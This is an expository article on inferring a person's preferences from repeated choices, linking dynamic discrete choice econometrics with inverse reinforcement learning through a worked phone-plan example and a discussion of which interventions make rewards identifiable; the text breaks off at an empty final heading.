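# Identifying human preferences by changing the choices people face

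## What does it mean to identify someone's preferences from their choices?

Preference identification is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. It matters to anyone who acts on another person's behalf, because people can seldom write down everything they care about, and an assistant has to infer the rest from their behaviour. Behaviour depends on how much the person enjoys each outcome, how patient they are, and what they expect each action to lead to. Different combinations of these can produce the same choices.

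Two fields have worked on this problem. Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, studies people who repeatedly choose among a few options while taking later consequences into account. Its best-known early work is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which worked back from a manager's decisions to the manager's objective. Rust described this as the "inverse" of the usual task. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterised all the rewards that could make a given pattern of behaviour optimal and offered three methods for picking one. Economists mostly wanted to predict how people would respond to untried policies, while computer scientists wanted rewards for training machines.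 Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the two fields have nonetheless arrived at very similar mathematics.

### A model of repeated choice

Suppose a person subscribes to one of two phone plans, A and B. Each month they either keep their current plan or apply to switch. Every application succeeds, and the switch takes effect at the start of the next month. Over a long period, they apply in 20% of their months on plan A and 75% of their months on plan B.

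Both fields would describe this as a Markov decision process, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the action taken. It has five ingredients:

- The situations s, here "on plan A" and "on plan B".
- The actions a, here "keep" and "switch", where "switch" means applying.
- The transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), the chances that action a in situation s leads to situation s' next period. Here they are all 0 or 1, since keeping always preserves the plan and applying always changes it.
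- The reward r(s,a), the immediate satisfaction from taking action a in situation s, which economists call flow utility. There are four rewards in the example. The reward r(A, keep) is the satisfaction of a month on plan A without paperwork, and r(A, switch) is that of a month on plan A with the bother of an application.
- The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1 by which the person multiplies satisfaction that arrives one period later. In the example the true β is 0.5, so next month's satisfaction counts for half and that of the month after for a quarter. This is very impatient for a monthly decision, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

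The situations, actions and transition probabilities together make up the environment. The reward and the discount factor belong to the person.

The value V(s) is the total discounted satisfaction that the person can expect from situation s onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the person takes action a first:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over the possible next situations s'.

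On plan A, this gives Q(A, keep) = r(A, keep) + 0.5 V(A) and Q(A, switch) = r(A, switch) + 0.5 V(B). So if life on plan B is good enough, applying to switch can be worthwhile even though nobody enjoys filling in the form.

### Why choices look random

Barring exact ties, a person who always took the action with the highest Q would be perfectly predictable. On plan A, they would apply either every month or never, so the 20% in the example would be impossible.

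Rust ran into this difficulty in the records of a bus garage. Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, had to decide each month which engines to replace. Rust had about ten years of monthly records on 162 buses and used the records for 104 of those buses. Among other things, he hoped to estimate how much Zurcher thought the company lost in customer goodwill when a bus broke down, which the records did not show. If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule in Rust's simplest model would be to replace every engine once it reached a certain mileage. Zurcher actually replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles.

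A common remedy was to add an error term to the model's predictions. Rust rejected this as inconsistent, because it assumes that Zurcher optimises and then that he randomly fails to. He supposed instead that Zurcher observed things the statistician could not, perhaps an odd noise from the engine. Zurcher would then have a reason for every decision, and his decisions would look random only to the statistician.

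In the model, each action carries an extra satisfaction ε(a) each period, which the person knows before choosing and the observer never sees. The person takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Rust drew these extras from the extreme value, or Gumbel, distribution, a lopsided bell curve that has the great convenience of giving an exact formula for the choice probabilities π(a|s):

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ).

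The noise scale σ measures the size of the unobserved influences. For the probabilities to sum to one, the value must satisfy

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), summing over the available actions a.

Writing out Q turns this into a recursion, in which the value of each situation depends on the values of the situations that may follow it:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp([r(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]/σ).

Because β is below 1, exactly one set of values solves the equation. V(s) is now the person's expected total before the month's extras are known. It is higher than the best Q(s,a) because the person can choose whichever option turns out best that month. With two equally good actions, the difference is σ log 2, or about 0.69σ.

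Suppose the Q of one action is one unit higher than the Q of the only other action. The person takes the action with the higher Q 73% of the time if σ = 1, 98% of the time if σ = 0.25, and 56% of the time if σ = 4. These probabilities depend only on the ratio of Q to σ, so doubling both σ and every reward would not change the person's behaviour. The phone-plan example sets σ = 1, which fixes the unit of satisfaction.

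The standard version gets this convenience by assuming that the extras are drawn afresh each month, so last month's extra doesn't help predict this month's beyond what the observer already sees. A subscriber who is quietly annoyed with the phone company for half a year would violate this assumption. Rust himself called it strong, and Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and say it is made to keep computation manageable.

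Machine-learning researchers reached the same choice rule by another route. In entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, the person has no hidden reasons, but chooses the probabilities π(a|s) directly and receives, on top of the reward, a bonus of σ times the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely, so the bonus rewards varied behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent when the extras average zero and σ = 1. The same reward and discount factor then give the same Q, choice probabilities and distribution of observed histories, so no record of situations and actions, however long, could show which model is right.

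Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' reading because it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices. In a third reading, the variation is simply error. They point out that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an approach from 2007, works this way. It applies the same exponential formula, but to action values calculated as if the person would choose perfectly from the next period on, so its numbers differ.

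The choice of reading matters when an assistant considers locking the subscriber into whichever action has the higher Q. The lock helps if the odd applications are slips, but it makes the subscriber worse off if they come from good reasons the assistant cannot see or from enjoying variety.

### Identification and estimation

A feature of preference is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. All the preferences that fit such data equally well form the identified set. Identification depends on the kind of data, so a reward that can't be determined by just watching someone choose, however long, may be identified once the data include the person's responses to an experiment.

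Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, divide the work into two steps. The first is to estimate the person's policy and the transition probabilities by counting. For example, the share of visits to situation s in which the person takes action a approaches π(a|s) as the record grows. The second step is to treat both as known exactly and work out which rewards are consistent with them. Identification concerns only the second step, so it leaves aside the estimation error that comes from having a finite record.

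In the phone-plan example, someone who watched 20 months on plan B would expect 15 applications, but 13 or 17 would be no surprise. More months of data would solve this estimation problem. But if two different sets of rewards both implied application rates of exactly 20% and 75%, even a century of records could not show which set was correct. The example has four unknown rewards and only two independent application rates, which suggests that observing choices will not be enough to identify the rewards.

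The bus engines are a real example of the first kind of problem. Rust concluded that the data "clearly reject" the idea that Zurcher ignored the future. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, points out that the test's p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, and reports errors in the original analysis. Rust had assumed the general form of the cost function in advance. Given that form, data on more buses could settle whether Zurcher looked ahead, but data on any number of buses observed under the same conditions might not show whether the form was right.

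"Only one possible value" also needs some care, because some rewards differ only in notation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who always takes the best action and whose reward depends only on the situation. If four situations give this person rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the person will behave in every possible environment exactly as if the rewards were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this "representational unidentifiability" and see no point in trying to remove it. They use "experimental unidentifiability" for rewards that differ in substance but produce the same behaviour in the environments tried so far. Under the noisy choice rule, an observer can learn slightly more. With σ fixed at 1, the predictability of the person's choices reveals how large the differences in reward are, so the observer can at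 best learn the reward up to an added constant.

Every reward in the identified set gives the same forecast of next month's application rate if conditions stay the same, so someone who only wants that forecast doesn't need to know which reward is right. But Rawat and Rust note that rewards which fit equally well under one set of transition probabilities generally predict different behaviour under another. An assistant that relies on the wrong reward may therefore make bad predictions when conditions change, though the behaviour that follows the change can also show which rewards are wrong.

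### Kinds of intervention

In an intervention, the assistant deliberately changes a person's options, the consequences or duration of those options, or the information about them. The table lists the main kinds.

| Intervention | What it alters in the model | Phone-plan example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing where actions lead | Transition probabilities | Only half of all applications succeed |
| Adding or removing options | Available actions | A third plan becomes available, or switching is closed for a month |
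| Paying | A payment on top of the reward | A credit for each month on plan B |
| Changing duration | How long consequences last, or when the choices end | A switch binds the person for six months |
| Informing | What the person believes about consequences | The person sees next month's likely bill on each plan |

Two of these need more than the basic model. A payment helps the assistant infer the size of other rewards only if the assistant knows how money translates into satisfaction. Information has no effect on a person who already knows the transition probabilities, as the model has assumed so far. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one.

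According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most early work on inverse reinforcement learning took the environment as given. An early exception is *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008). It considers an interested party, such as a teacher or an online shop, that can offer incentives, modify the available actions, alter transition probabilities or change the set of situations. In the method it develops, which uses incentives, the interested party guesses the person's reward, offers a payment that would bring about the desired behaviour if the guess were right, and observes what the person does. If the person does something else, the guess was wrong, and the response also rules out other candidate rewards. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 situations, the process took about ten rounds on average.

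Zhang and Parkes wanted to steer behaviour, so their procedure stops as soon as the person does what the interested party wants, whether or not the guessed reward is correct. It also requires that the person's reward stays the same throughout and that the person does not act strategically to get better offers later. Amin and Singh aimed to identify the reward itself. Their learner chooses whole environments, much as a psychologist rearranges a maze to find out what a mouse wants.

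Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) later simulated mazes of this sort in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The mazes contain three goal squares and some patches of lava, and the expert walks to the nearest goal while avoiding the lava. In a single fixed maze, the expert visits the same goal every time, so the observer never learns that the other two exist. The paper's algorithm chose each new maze based on what the expert had done in earlier ones, which let it locate all three goals and most of the lava within three rounds.

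## What can an assistant learn by watching without changing anything?

An assistant that watched the phone-plan subscriber for long enough would know their application rates (20% on plan A, 75% on plan B) and where each action leads. If it also knew the discount factor (0.5) and the noise scale (1), it could work out some facts about the reward exactly, but it could never learn the rest just by watching.

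### From choice probabilities to action values

In 1993 the economists V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to work backwards from choice probabilities to action values. Under the choice rule, σ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Both actions in a situation share the same V(s), so it drops out when the observer subtracts one from the other:

σ log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a').

On plan A, the subscriber is four times as likely to keep the plan as to apply to switch, so Q(A, keep) exceeds Q(A, switch) by log 4, or 1.386. On plan B, they are three times as likely to apply to switch as to keep the plan, so Q(B, switch) exceeds Q(B, keep) by log 3, or 1.099.

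The logarithm comes from assuming Gumbel-distributed noise. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) uses a general form of the inversion that works for any noise distribution the observer assumes. For the subscriber, normally distributed noise would change the ratio of the gap on plan A to the gap on plan B only from 1.26 to 1.25. The choice of distribution would matter more for actions that a person almost never takes.

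These gaps compare whole futures, so each one mixes this month's satisfaction with what comes later. Writing out Q gives one equation for each plan:

r(A, keep) − r(A, switch) + 0.5[V(A) − V(B)] = 1.386

r(B, switch) − r(B, keep) + 0.5[V(A) − V(B)] = 1.099

The subscriber might keep plan A because they dislike the form or because they expect to be better off on plan A next month, and the assistant sees only the combined effect of these two reasons. It also never sees a direct choice between a month on plan A and a month on plan B, because the subscriber is already on one of them when the month begins.

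### One reward for every set of values

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit. Pick any number V(s) for each situation. As long as the person takes every action with some positive probability, exactly one reward produces the observed choices and gives the person those values:

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s').

The proof is short. Moving the last term to the left gives

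r(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') = σ log π(a|s) + V(s).

The left-hand side is what appears inside the recursion for the value of a situation. Substituting the right-hand side turns the recursion into

σ log Σ exp(log π(a|s) + V(s)/σ) = V(s) + σ log Σ π(a|s) = V(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. The chosen numbers therefore solve the recursion. The recursion has only one solution, so they are the person's true values under this reward. It follows that Q(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s), and the choice rule gives back the observed probabilities.

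No other reward produces both the choices π and the values V. For any reward that does, the choice rule requires σ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') − V(s), and solving for r(s,a) gives the same formula.

Cao and colleagues also explain this result by counting. With n situations and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each situation sum to one, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent. That leaves n missing numbers, the values V(s), one for each situation. One of these is harmless, since raising every V(s) by 1 raises every reward by 1 − β and doesn't change behaviour, but the other n − 1 matter. The assistant is missing one such number for the subscriber, V(A) − V(B), and would be missing 999 for someone it followed through 1,000 situations.

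Rust proved in a 1994 lemma that adding V(s) − β Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') to a reward, for any function V, leaves the person's choices unchanged. Computer scientists call this potential shaping, with Φ = −V. Cao and colleagues later proved that, in a single known environment, only rewards that differ by a term of this form fit the same choices.

Magnac and Thesmar asked how much an observer can't determine when the discount factor β and the noise distribution are also unknown. In their two-period model, if the observer fixes both of these, along with the person's present and future preferences for one reference action, exactly one set of remaining rewards fits the data. Fixing them differently gives another set that fits just as well, so the data don't determine β either. Magnac and Thesmar connect this to Charles Manski's 1993 result that any forward-looking model has an equivalent in which the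 person ignores the future (β = 0).

### A rival reward for the subscriber

The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward log π(a|s). The table compares this reward with the true one. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference, so both columns show satisfaction relative to a month of keeping plan B.

| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping plan A | 2.667 | 1.163 |
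| Applying on plan A | 2.785 | −0.223 |
| Keeping plan B | 0 | 0 |
| Applying on plan B | −0.405 | 1.099 |
| V(A) − V(B) | 3.008 | 0 |

Both columns imply application rates of exactly 20% and 75%, but on each plan, applying is pleasant in one column and unpleasant in the other. Under the true reward, applying is mildly pleasant on plan A (by 0.118) and unpleasant on plan B (by 0.405). Under the rival, it is very unpleasant on plan A (by 1.386) and very pleasant on plan B (by 1.099). The subscriber actually puts up with the form on plan B to get back to plan A. Under the rival, they fill it in because they enjoy it, and they don't care where it leads. An assistant that believed the rival would see no reason to spare them the form on plan B.

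Every situation has the same value under the rival, so changing the discount factor β does not change the predicted choices. The rival therefore fits at any β from 0 to 0.99, which is a simple example of Manski's point. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods for inverse reinforcement learning in effect treat the value as constant, and so tacitly assume that the person is short-sighted.

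Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the rival reward, log π, still correctly measures the difference in value between any two rules of behaviour, provided that the starting point, the transition probabilities and β stay the same. This works because the extra terms V(s) − βV(s') cancel from one month to the next, leaving only the V of the starting situation, which both rules share. Starting on plan A, for example, keeping it forever beats moving to plan B and staying there by 2.549 under both the true reward and the rival.

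By the same argument, the rival correctly predicts what the person would do if some options were removed and the rest still led where they used to. But the two rewards can disagree if the assistant discounts the future differently from the subscriber. If it used a discount factor of 0.9, giving the future more weight than the subscriber does, the gap between the two courses would be 23.9 under the true reward and 11.9 under the rival.

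### Filling the gap by assumption

Econometricians usually get around the problem by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in every situation, and they often set it to zero. Kang sets out why this is enough. Call the action a*. The choice rule links Q(s,a*) to V(s), and the definition of Q links it to the values of the situations that follow. Combining the two gives

V(s) = r(s,a*) − σ log π(a*|s) + β Σ P(s'|s,a*)V(s').

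V is the only unknown in this equation, which has exactly one solution because β is below 1. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives every other reward.

If an analyst treats keeping a plan as doing nothing and sets its reward to zero on both plans, the equation gives V(A) = 0.446 and V(B) = 2.773. The reward for applying is then −2.549 on plan A and 2.262 on plan B. These rewards fit the data perfectly, but they are even further from the truth than the rival.

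The two zeros imply that a month on plan A is exactly as good as a month on plan B, when it is really 2.667 better. The only remaining explanation for the subscriber's eagerness to leave plan B is that they enjoy filling in the form. If the company stopped acting on applications, the subscriber would apply in 40% of months on plan B, but this reward predicts 91%.

In a one-off choice the assumption would be harmless, because only differences between actions matter. But in repeated choice, raising both of plan A's rewards also makes people on plan B keener to switch. Sources differ on how to describe the assumption. Kang calls it a normalisation, on the grounds that it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". According to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), the data alone cannot refute the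 assumption, but the assumption may change the model's predictions about new conditions.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives a test for normalisations. A true normalisation only picks one description from a set of equivalent ones, so nothing the model identifies can depend on the pick. Measuring all the subscriber's rewards relative to the reward of keeping plan B passes this test. Setting the reward of keeping to zero on both plans fails it, as the 91% shows. Gao describes this kind of assumption in dynamic discrete choice as "famously not free".

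Percentages can mislead even when the choice of zero point is otherwise harmless. Gao's example is a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius and 3.6% in kelvin. Likewise, applying on plan A comes out 4% better than keeping it in the table's figures, a percentage that depends entirely on setting the zero at plan B.

Some predictions are correct even when an assumption behind them is wrong. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a 2014 result by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki on models in which researchers set one of three components of profit to zero. These models still correctly predict the effect of a policy that adds a known amount to profits. For other policies, the error can be large enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect. The subscriber's assistant could therefore safely predict the response to a monthly credit on plan B if it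 knew what the credit was worth to them.

The assumption is most believable when the action takes the person out of the problem. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read fiction in instalments. A reader who quits receives zero and never comes back, which seems reasonable unless stopping on a cliffhanger is itself annoying. The phone subscriber cannot leave this way, because they are on one plan or the other every month.

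Van der Laan and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption is enough. Instead of knowing the reward of one action, the analyst can know the average reward under some reference rule of behaviour ν in each situation:

Σ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), summing over the available actions a.

Here g(s) is the known average, which is often zero. A rule that always takes the same action gives the usual assumption. If the rule instead uses a coin toss each month to decide whether the subscriber applies, its true average reward on the table's scale is 2.726 on plan A and −0.203 on plan B. Knowing those two numbers would let the assistant recover all four rewards. If it wrongly assumed both averages were zero, it would put V(A) − V(B) at 0.079 and end up close to the rival.

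This version has a practical advantage, because an average can be easier to measure than to guess. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest estimating g(s) from separate data in which someone recorded rewards for actions that followed the reference rule. For the subscriber, these rewards might be satisfaction ratings, but the assistant would have to convert them into the units that σ sets, and the ratings alone don't determine the conversion rate.

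### When only the situation matters

Another way to close the gap is to assume that the reward depends on the situation and never on the action. There are then only n rewards to find. Immediate rewards cancel when the observer compares two actions in the same situation, so any preference between them must come from where they lead:

σ log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)) = β Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a')] V(s').

The assistant can sometimes tell from the subscriber's choices that reward doesn't depend only on the plan, whereas it can't check the assumption of a known action this way. The subscriber's choices on plan A would require V(A) − V(B) to be 2.773, and those on plan B would require 2.197. No reward that depends only on the plan fits both, so the assistant can conclude that the subscriber also cares about the form.

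For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using the values that come closest to satisfying all the equations. Here those values give V(A) − V(B) = 2.485, which puts the form's annoyance to the subscriber at 0.144 on either plan. An assistant would get the same answer from the natural guess that the form is equally annoying on both plans. That guess is wrong, but it gives keeping plan A a value of 2.406, much closer to the true 2.667 than the rival's 1.163.

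Even when a reward of this kind fits, others may fit too. Cao and colleagues show that, in environments without chance, the reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the situations. Two situations are linked if the person can reach either of them from the same starting point, depending on the action they take. Plans A and B meet this condition, because someone on plan A can have either plan next month.

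A person whose life alternates between summer and winter fails the test. Summer follows winter whatever they do, so no link joins a summer situation to a winter one. With β = 0.5, adding 1 to every winter reward and subtracting 2 from every summer reward would leave their behaviour unchanged. The assistant could learn what they like to do in each season, but not which season they prefer.

Rewards are harder to recover from a person's choices when actions have random outcomes. Suppose that in every situation one action leads to plan C for certain, and the other leads to plan A or plan B with equal probability. Raising the reward of plan A by 1 and lowering that of plan B by 1 changes neither action's expected reward, so the person's choices never show which of the two plans they prefer. Cao and colleagues show that the linking condition still works if each situation offers at least as many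 actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next situations.

A popular machine-learning method depends on these conditions. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a classifier to tell a person's behaviour from an imitator's and tries to split the classifier's score into a reward and a correction for future value. Rawat and Rust recount its best-known demonstration, in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. With the reward this method had learned, the ant developed a new crawling gait, while an ant trained by pure imitation failed completely.

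Kang shows, however, that even when training works perfectly, the score in a deterministic environment is log π(a|s), which Hotz and Miller's inversion already provides. Recovering the true reward from it requires further conditions, including that the reward doesn't depend on actions and that situations are linked. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely meet such conditions, since people usually care about what they do as well as the situation it leads to.

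## Which changes to the choices reveal the reward?

An intervention helps the assistant learn the reward only if the rewards that fit the subscriber's past choices lead to different predictions about what the subscriber will do next. If the predictions are all the same, the assistant could have worked out the result in advance.

The economists Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, ask which effects of an untried policy a researcher can forecast from past behaviour alone. When past behaviour does not determine a policy's effect, trying that policy is a promising experiment for an assistant, because people's responses could reveal something new about the reward.

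The table shows how often the subscriber would apply to switch after various changes, under the true reward and under the rival reward from the previous section. The rival fits the original application rates equally well but gives both plans the same value. In the last two rows, the company replaces both plans with a plan C, which is equally good whichever plan the subscriber had before. The assistant knows that the discount factor β is 0.5 and the noise scale σ is 1.

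| Change | Plan A, true reward | Plan A, rival | Plan B, true reward | Plan B, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| Applications from plan B always fail | 10.4% | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| A credit worth 1 unit for each month on plan B | 29.5% | 29.5% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| No applications allowed on plan B | 6.8% | 6.8% | – | – |
| A 50% chance each month that plan C replaces both plans | 34.9% | 20% | 58.3% | 75% |
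| Plan C certain to replace both plans next month | 52.9% | 20% | 40% | 75% |

### Changing where actions lead

Suppose the assistant announces that applications from plan B will now fail, although the subscriber can still send them. The subscriber then applies in 40% of months on plan B, down from 75%.

Before the announcement, the log odds of applying on plan B mixed the immediate reward with the value of getting back to plan A:

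r(B, switch) − r(B, keep) + 0.5[V(A) − V(B)] = log(0.75/0.25) = 1.099.

Now both actions lead to plan B, so the future is the same either way and only the immediate rewards matter:

r(B, switch) − r(B, keep) = log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405.

The log odds have fallen by 1.504. This is the part that was due to future rewards, so V(A) − V(B) = 1.504/0.5 = 3.008. This difference was the only missing number that mattered, and with it the formula of Cao and colleagues gives all four rewards up to a constant.

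The assistant can also check the result against the subscriber's behaviour on plan A, which it has not yet used. Moving to plan B is less attractive when there is no way back, and the recovered rewards predict that applying on plan A will fall from 20% to 10.4%. If it stayed at 20%, something in the model would be wrong. Perhaps the subscriber didn't believe the announcement, or β isn't 0.5.

In the model, the subscriber still sends the form in 40% of months after applying stops working, because the unobserved extras ε belong to the act of applying. If the subscriber's hidden reasons were instead about plan A, such as a trip abroad that month, they would disappear along with the chance of getting the plan. The assistant would then mistake the loss of those reasons for a dislike of the form.

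The same calculation works with any number of situations. Let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the original and changed environments. The reward is the same in both, so the two versions of Cao and colleagues' formula must agree for every situation and action:

V₁(s) − β Σ P₁(s'|s,a)V₁(s') − V₂(s) + β Σ P₂(s'|s,a)V₂(s') = σ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

The assistant knows everything here except the values. With n situations and k actions, it has nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. In the phone-plan example there are four of each, where q is the new application rate on plan A:

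| Equation | V₁(A) | V₁(B) | V₂(A) | V₂(B) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep on A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | log((1 − q)/0.8) |
| Keep on B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | log(0.6/0.25) = 0.875 |
| Apply on A | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | log(q/0.2) |
| Apply on B | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | log(0.4/0.75) = −0.629 |

Subtracting the second row from the fourth gives −0.5[V₁(A) − V₁(B)] = −1.504, as before. The third row is twice the first minus the second, so it adds no information about the values but serves as the check. Its right-hand side must also be twice the first minus the second, which requires q = 0.130(1 − q)², so q is 10.4%.

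Only three of the four rows are independent, but that is the most any intervention of this kind could give. Adding a constant to all the rewards shifts the values in both environments without affecting choices, so choices can never reveal that constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, an observer with two environments can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the table of coefficients has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of independent rows. With three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

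Cao and colleagues had earlier stated a condition that turns out to be equivalent. They call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w₁(s) − β Σ P₁(s'|s,a)w₁(s') = w₂(s) − β Σ P₂(s'|s,a)w₂(s')

can hold for all situations and actions only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Each side is a potential-shaping term, so it doesn't affect behaviour in its own environment. The condition therefore requires that no change to the reward, apart from a constant, goes unnoticed in both environments. It gives the idea behind the test, but the rank is much easier to compute.

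The test becomes simpler still when every situation keeps at least one action that leads where it did before, as keeping a plan does here. The equations for those actions force w₁ and w₂ to be equal. What remains, for each action whose consequences have changed, is

Σ [P₂(s'|s,a) − P₁(s'|s,a)] w(s') = 0.

With n situations, the assistant needs n − 1 independent changes in transition probabilities to leave only constant solutions. One change is enough for two phone plans, but 1,000 situations would require at least 999, which the assistant could spread over several smaller interventions.

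Changes that affect everything at once easily meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 situations and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. In their 100-square grid, lowering the chance of a random move from 40% to 20% was enough to recover the reward of every move from every square, up to a constant.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can make up for missing variation. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 situations, the same researchers varied only the volatility of productivity, and the rank reached 552, short of the 799 that the test required. It fell short partly because productivity is an exogenous variable, which a later section discusses. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the observer could recover the three weights exactly.

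### Passing the test without learning much

A rank of 2n − 1 guarantees an answer from unlimited data, but in practice the amount of data needed can be very large. Suppose only one in a hundred applications from plan B failed. The rank would still be 3, but the application rate on plan B would fall only from 75% to 74.8%. The assistant would need about 60,000 months of records to make the standard error of that rate as small as the drop. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how stable the solution is when the measured probabilities are slightly wrong. Rolland and colleagues add that errors in estimated transition probabilities can make a pair of environments seem to pass when it fails.

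Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, found this problem in data on American Airlines and Southwest. They were testing how much such data could reveal about how one airline's payoff from serving a route depends on whether the other serves it too. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the records, so its behaviour varied little. Even for the best-measured effect that passed the rank test, the confidence interval was 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the airlines' observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. They calculate that a tenth as much variation in a single rival's behaviour requires about a hundred times as much data.

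The phone company's announcement has a practical drawback, because anyone who moves to plan B is stuck there once applications from plan B fail. A subscriber on plan A would leave after about ten months on average and never return, and ten months is too short to tell 10.4% from 20% reliably. The assistant would need many subscribers with the same reward, or some way of moving people back to plan A.

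### Paying for existing options

The assistant would learn nothing new about how much the subscriber prefers plan A by offering a monthly credit on plan B. It can already forecast the response to a payment of known worth, as mentioned in the previous section, because every reward in the identified set predicts the same response.

To see why, take any reward r that fits the original choices, with values V. Every other reward that fits has the form

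r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + h(s) − β Σ P(s'|s,a)h(s')

for some function h, and gives the values V + h. Now add a known payment p(s,a) to both. If V* are the new values under r + p, then V* + h are the new values under r' + p, because the expression inside the recursion becomes

r(s,a) + p(s,a) + h(s) − β Σ P(s'|s,a)h(s') + β Σ P(s'|s,a)[V*(s') + h(s')],

and the two sums involving h cancel. What is left is the expression for r + p, plus h(s). Every action in a situation gains the same h(s), so the choice probabilities are identical.

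The cancellation depends on the transition probabilities staying the same. If the intervention also changes P to P₂, the second sum uses P₂ while the first still uses P, and the difference affects choices. This is why the failed applications worked. Liu and Lin point out that a subsidy does not count as a second environment if it does not change the transition probabilities.

The assistant can still learn from payments what money is worth to the subscriber. Suppose a $10 credit changes applications to 29.5% on plan A and 64.2% on plan B. The assistant can try different satisfaction values for the credit until its predictions match these rates, and it will find that $10 is worth one unit. The noise scale σ is therefore also worth $10. Once the assistant has learned the rewards from another intervention, it can convert the subscriber's dislike of the form on plan B, 0.405 units, to about $4.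 This conversion assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the subscriber.

The result covers only payments of a known size. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that researchers can forecast the effects of other changes to the reward only under restrictive conditions. One of their examples is a subsidy that covers a percentage of a firm's cost of entering a market. If the researcher wrongly sets the firm's fixed costs to zero, the estimated entry costs will be too high, so the predicted subsidy and the predicted response to it will be too large. Since different rewards imply different responses to such a subsidy, observing the actual response would help researchers identify the right reward.

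Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of switching land between uses were zero. They dropped this assumption and added land resale prices, which they treated as a measure of the missing values V. Both models predicted the same long-run response to a change in crop returns, but one predicted that a higher cost of replanting crops would increase planting and the other predicted that it would reduce it. Taxing fertiliser would therefore help an experimenter choose between the two models, but raising crop prices would not.

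### Taking options away

If the company removes an option and the others still lead where they did, the rewards that fit the observed choices still predict the same behavior, by the argument in the previous section. The assistant therefore learns nothing about the missing values from a ban either. For example, if the company banned applications from plan B, subscribers on plan A would be more reluctant to move to plan B, and their predicted application rate would be 6.8% under all of these rewards. The better experiment is to let people apply but ignore the form, because this separates the act of applying from its usual result.

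The same reasoning applies to lock-ins. Suppose anyone who switches must keep the new plan for six months. Behaviour will change because a bad switch now has worse consequences, but the assistant can predict the change from its existing records, as long as a month of having to keep a plan feels the same as a month of choosing to keep it. This is because a lock-in only removes the option of applying for a while, and the extra terms in the rival rewards cancel from one locked month to the next.

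### Offering a way out

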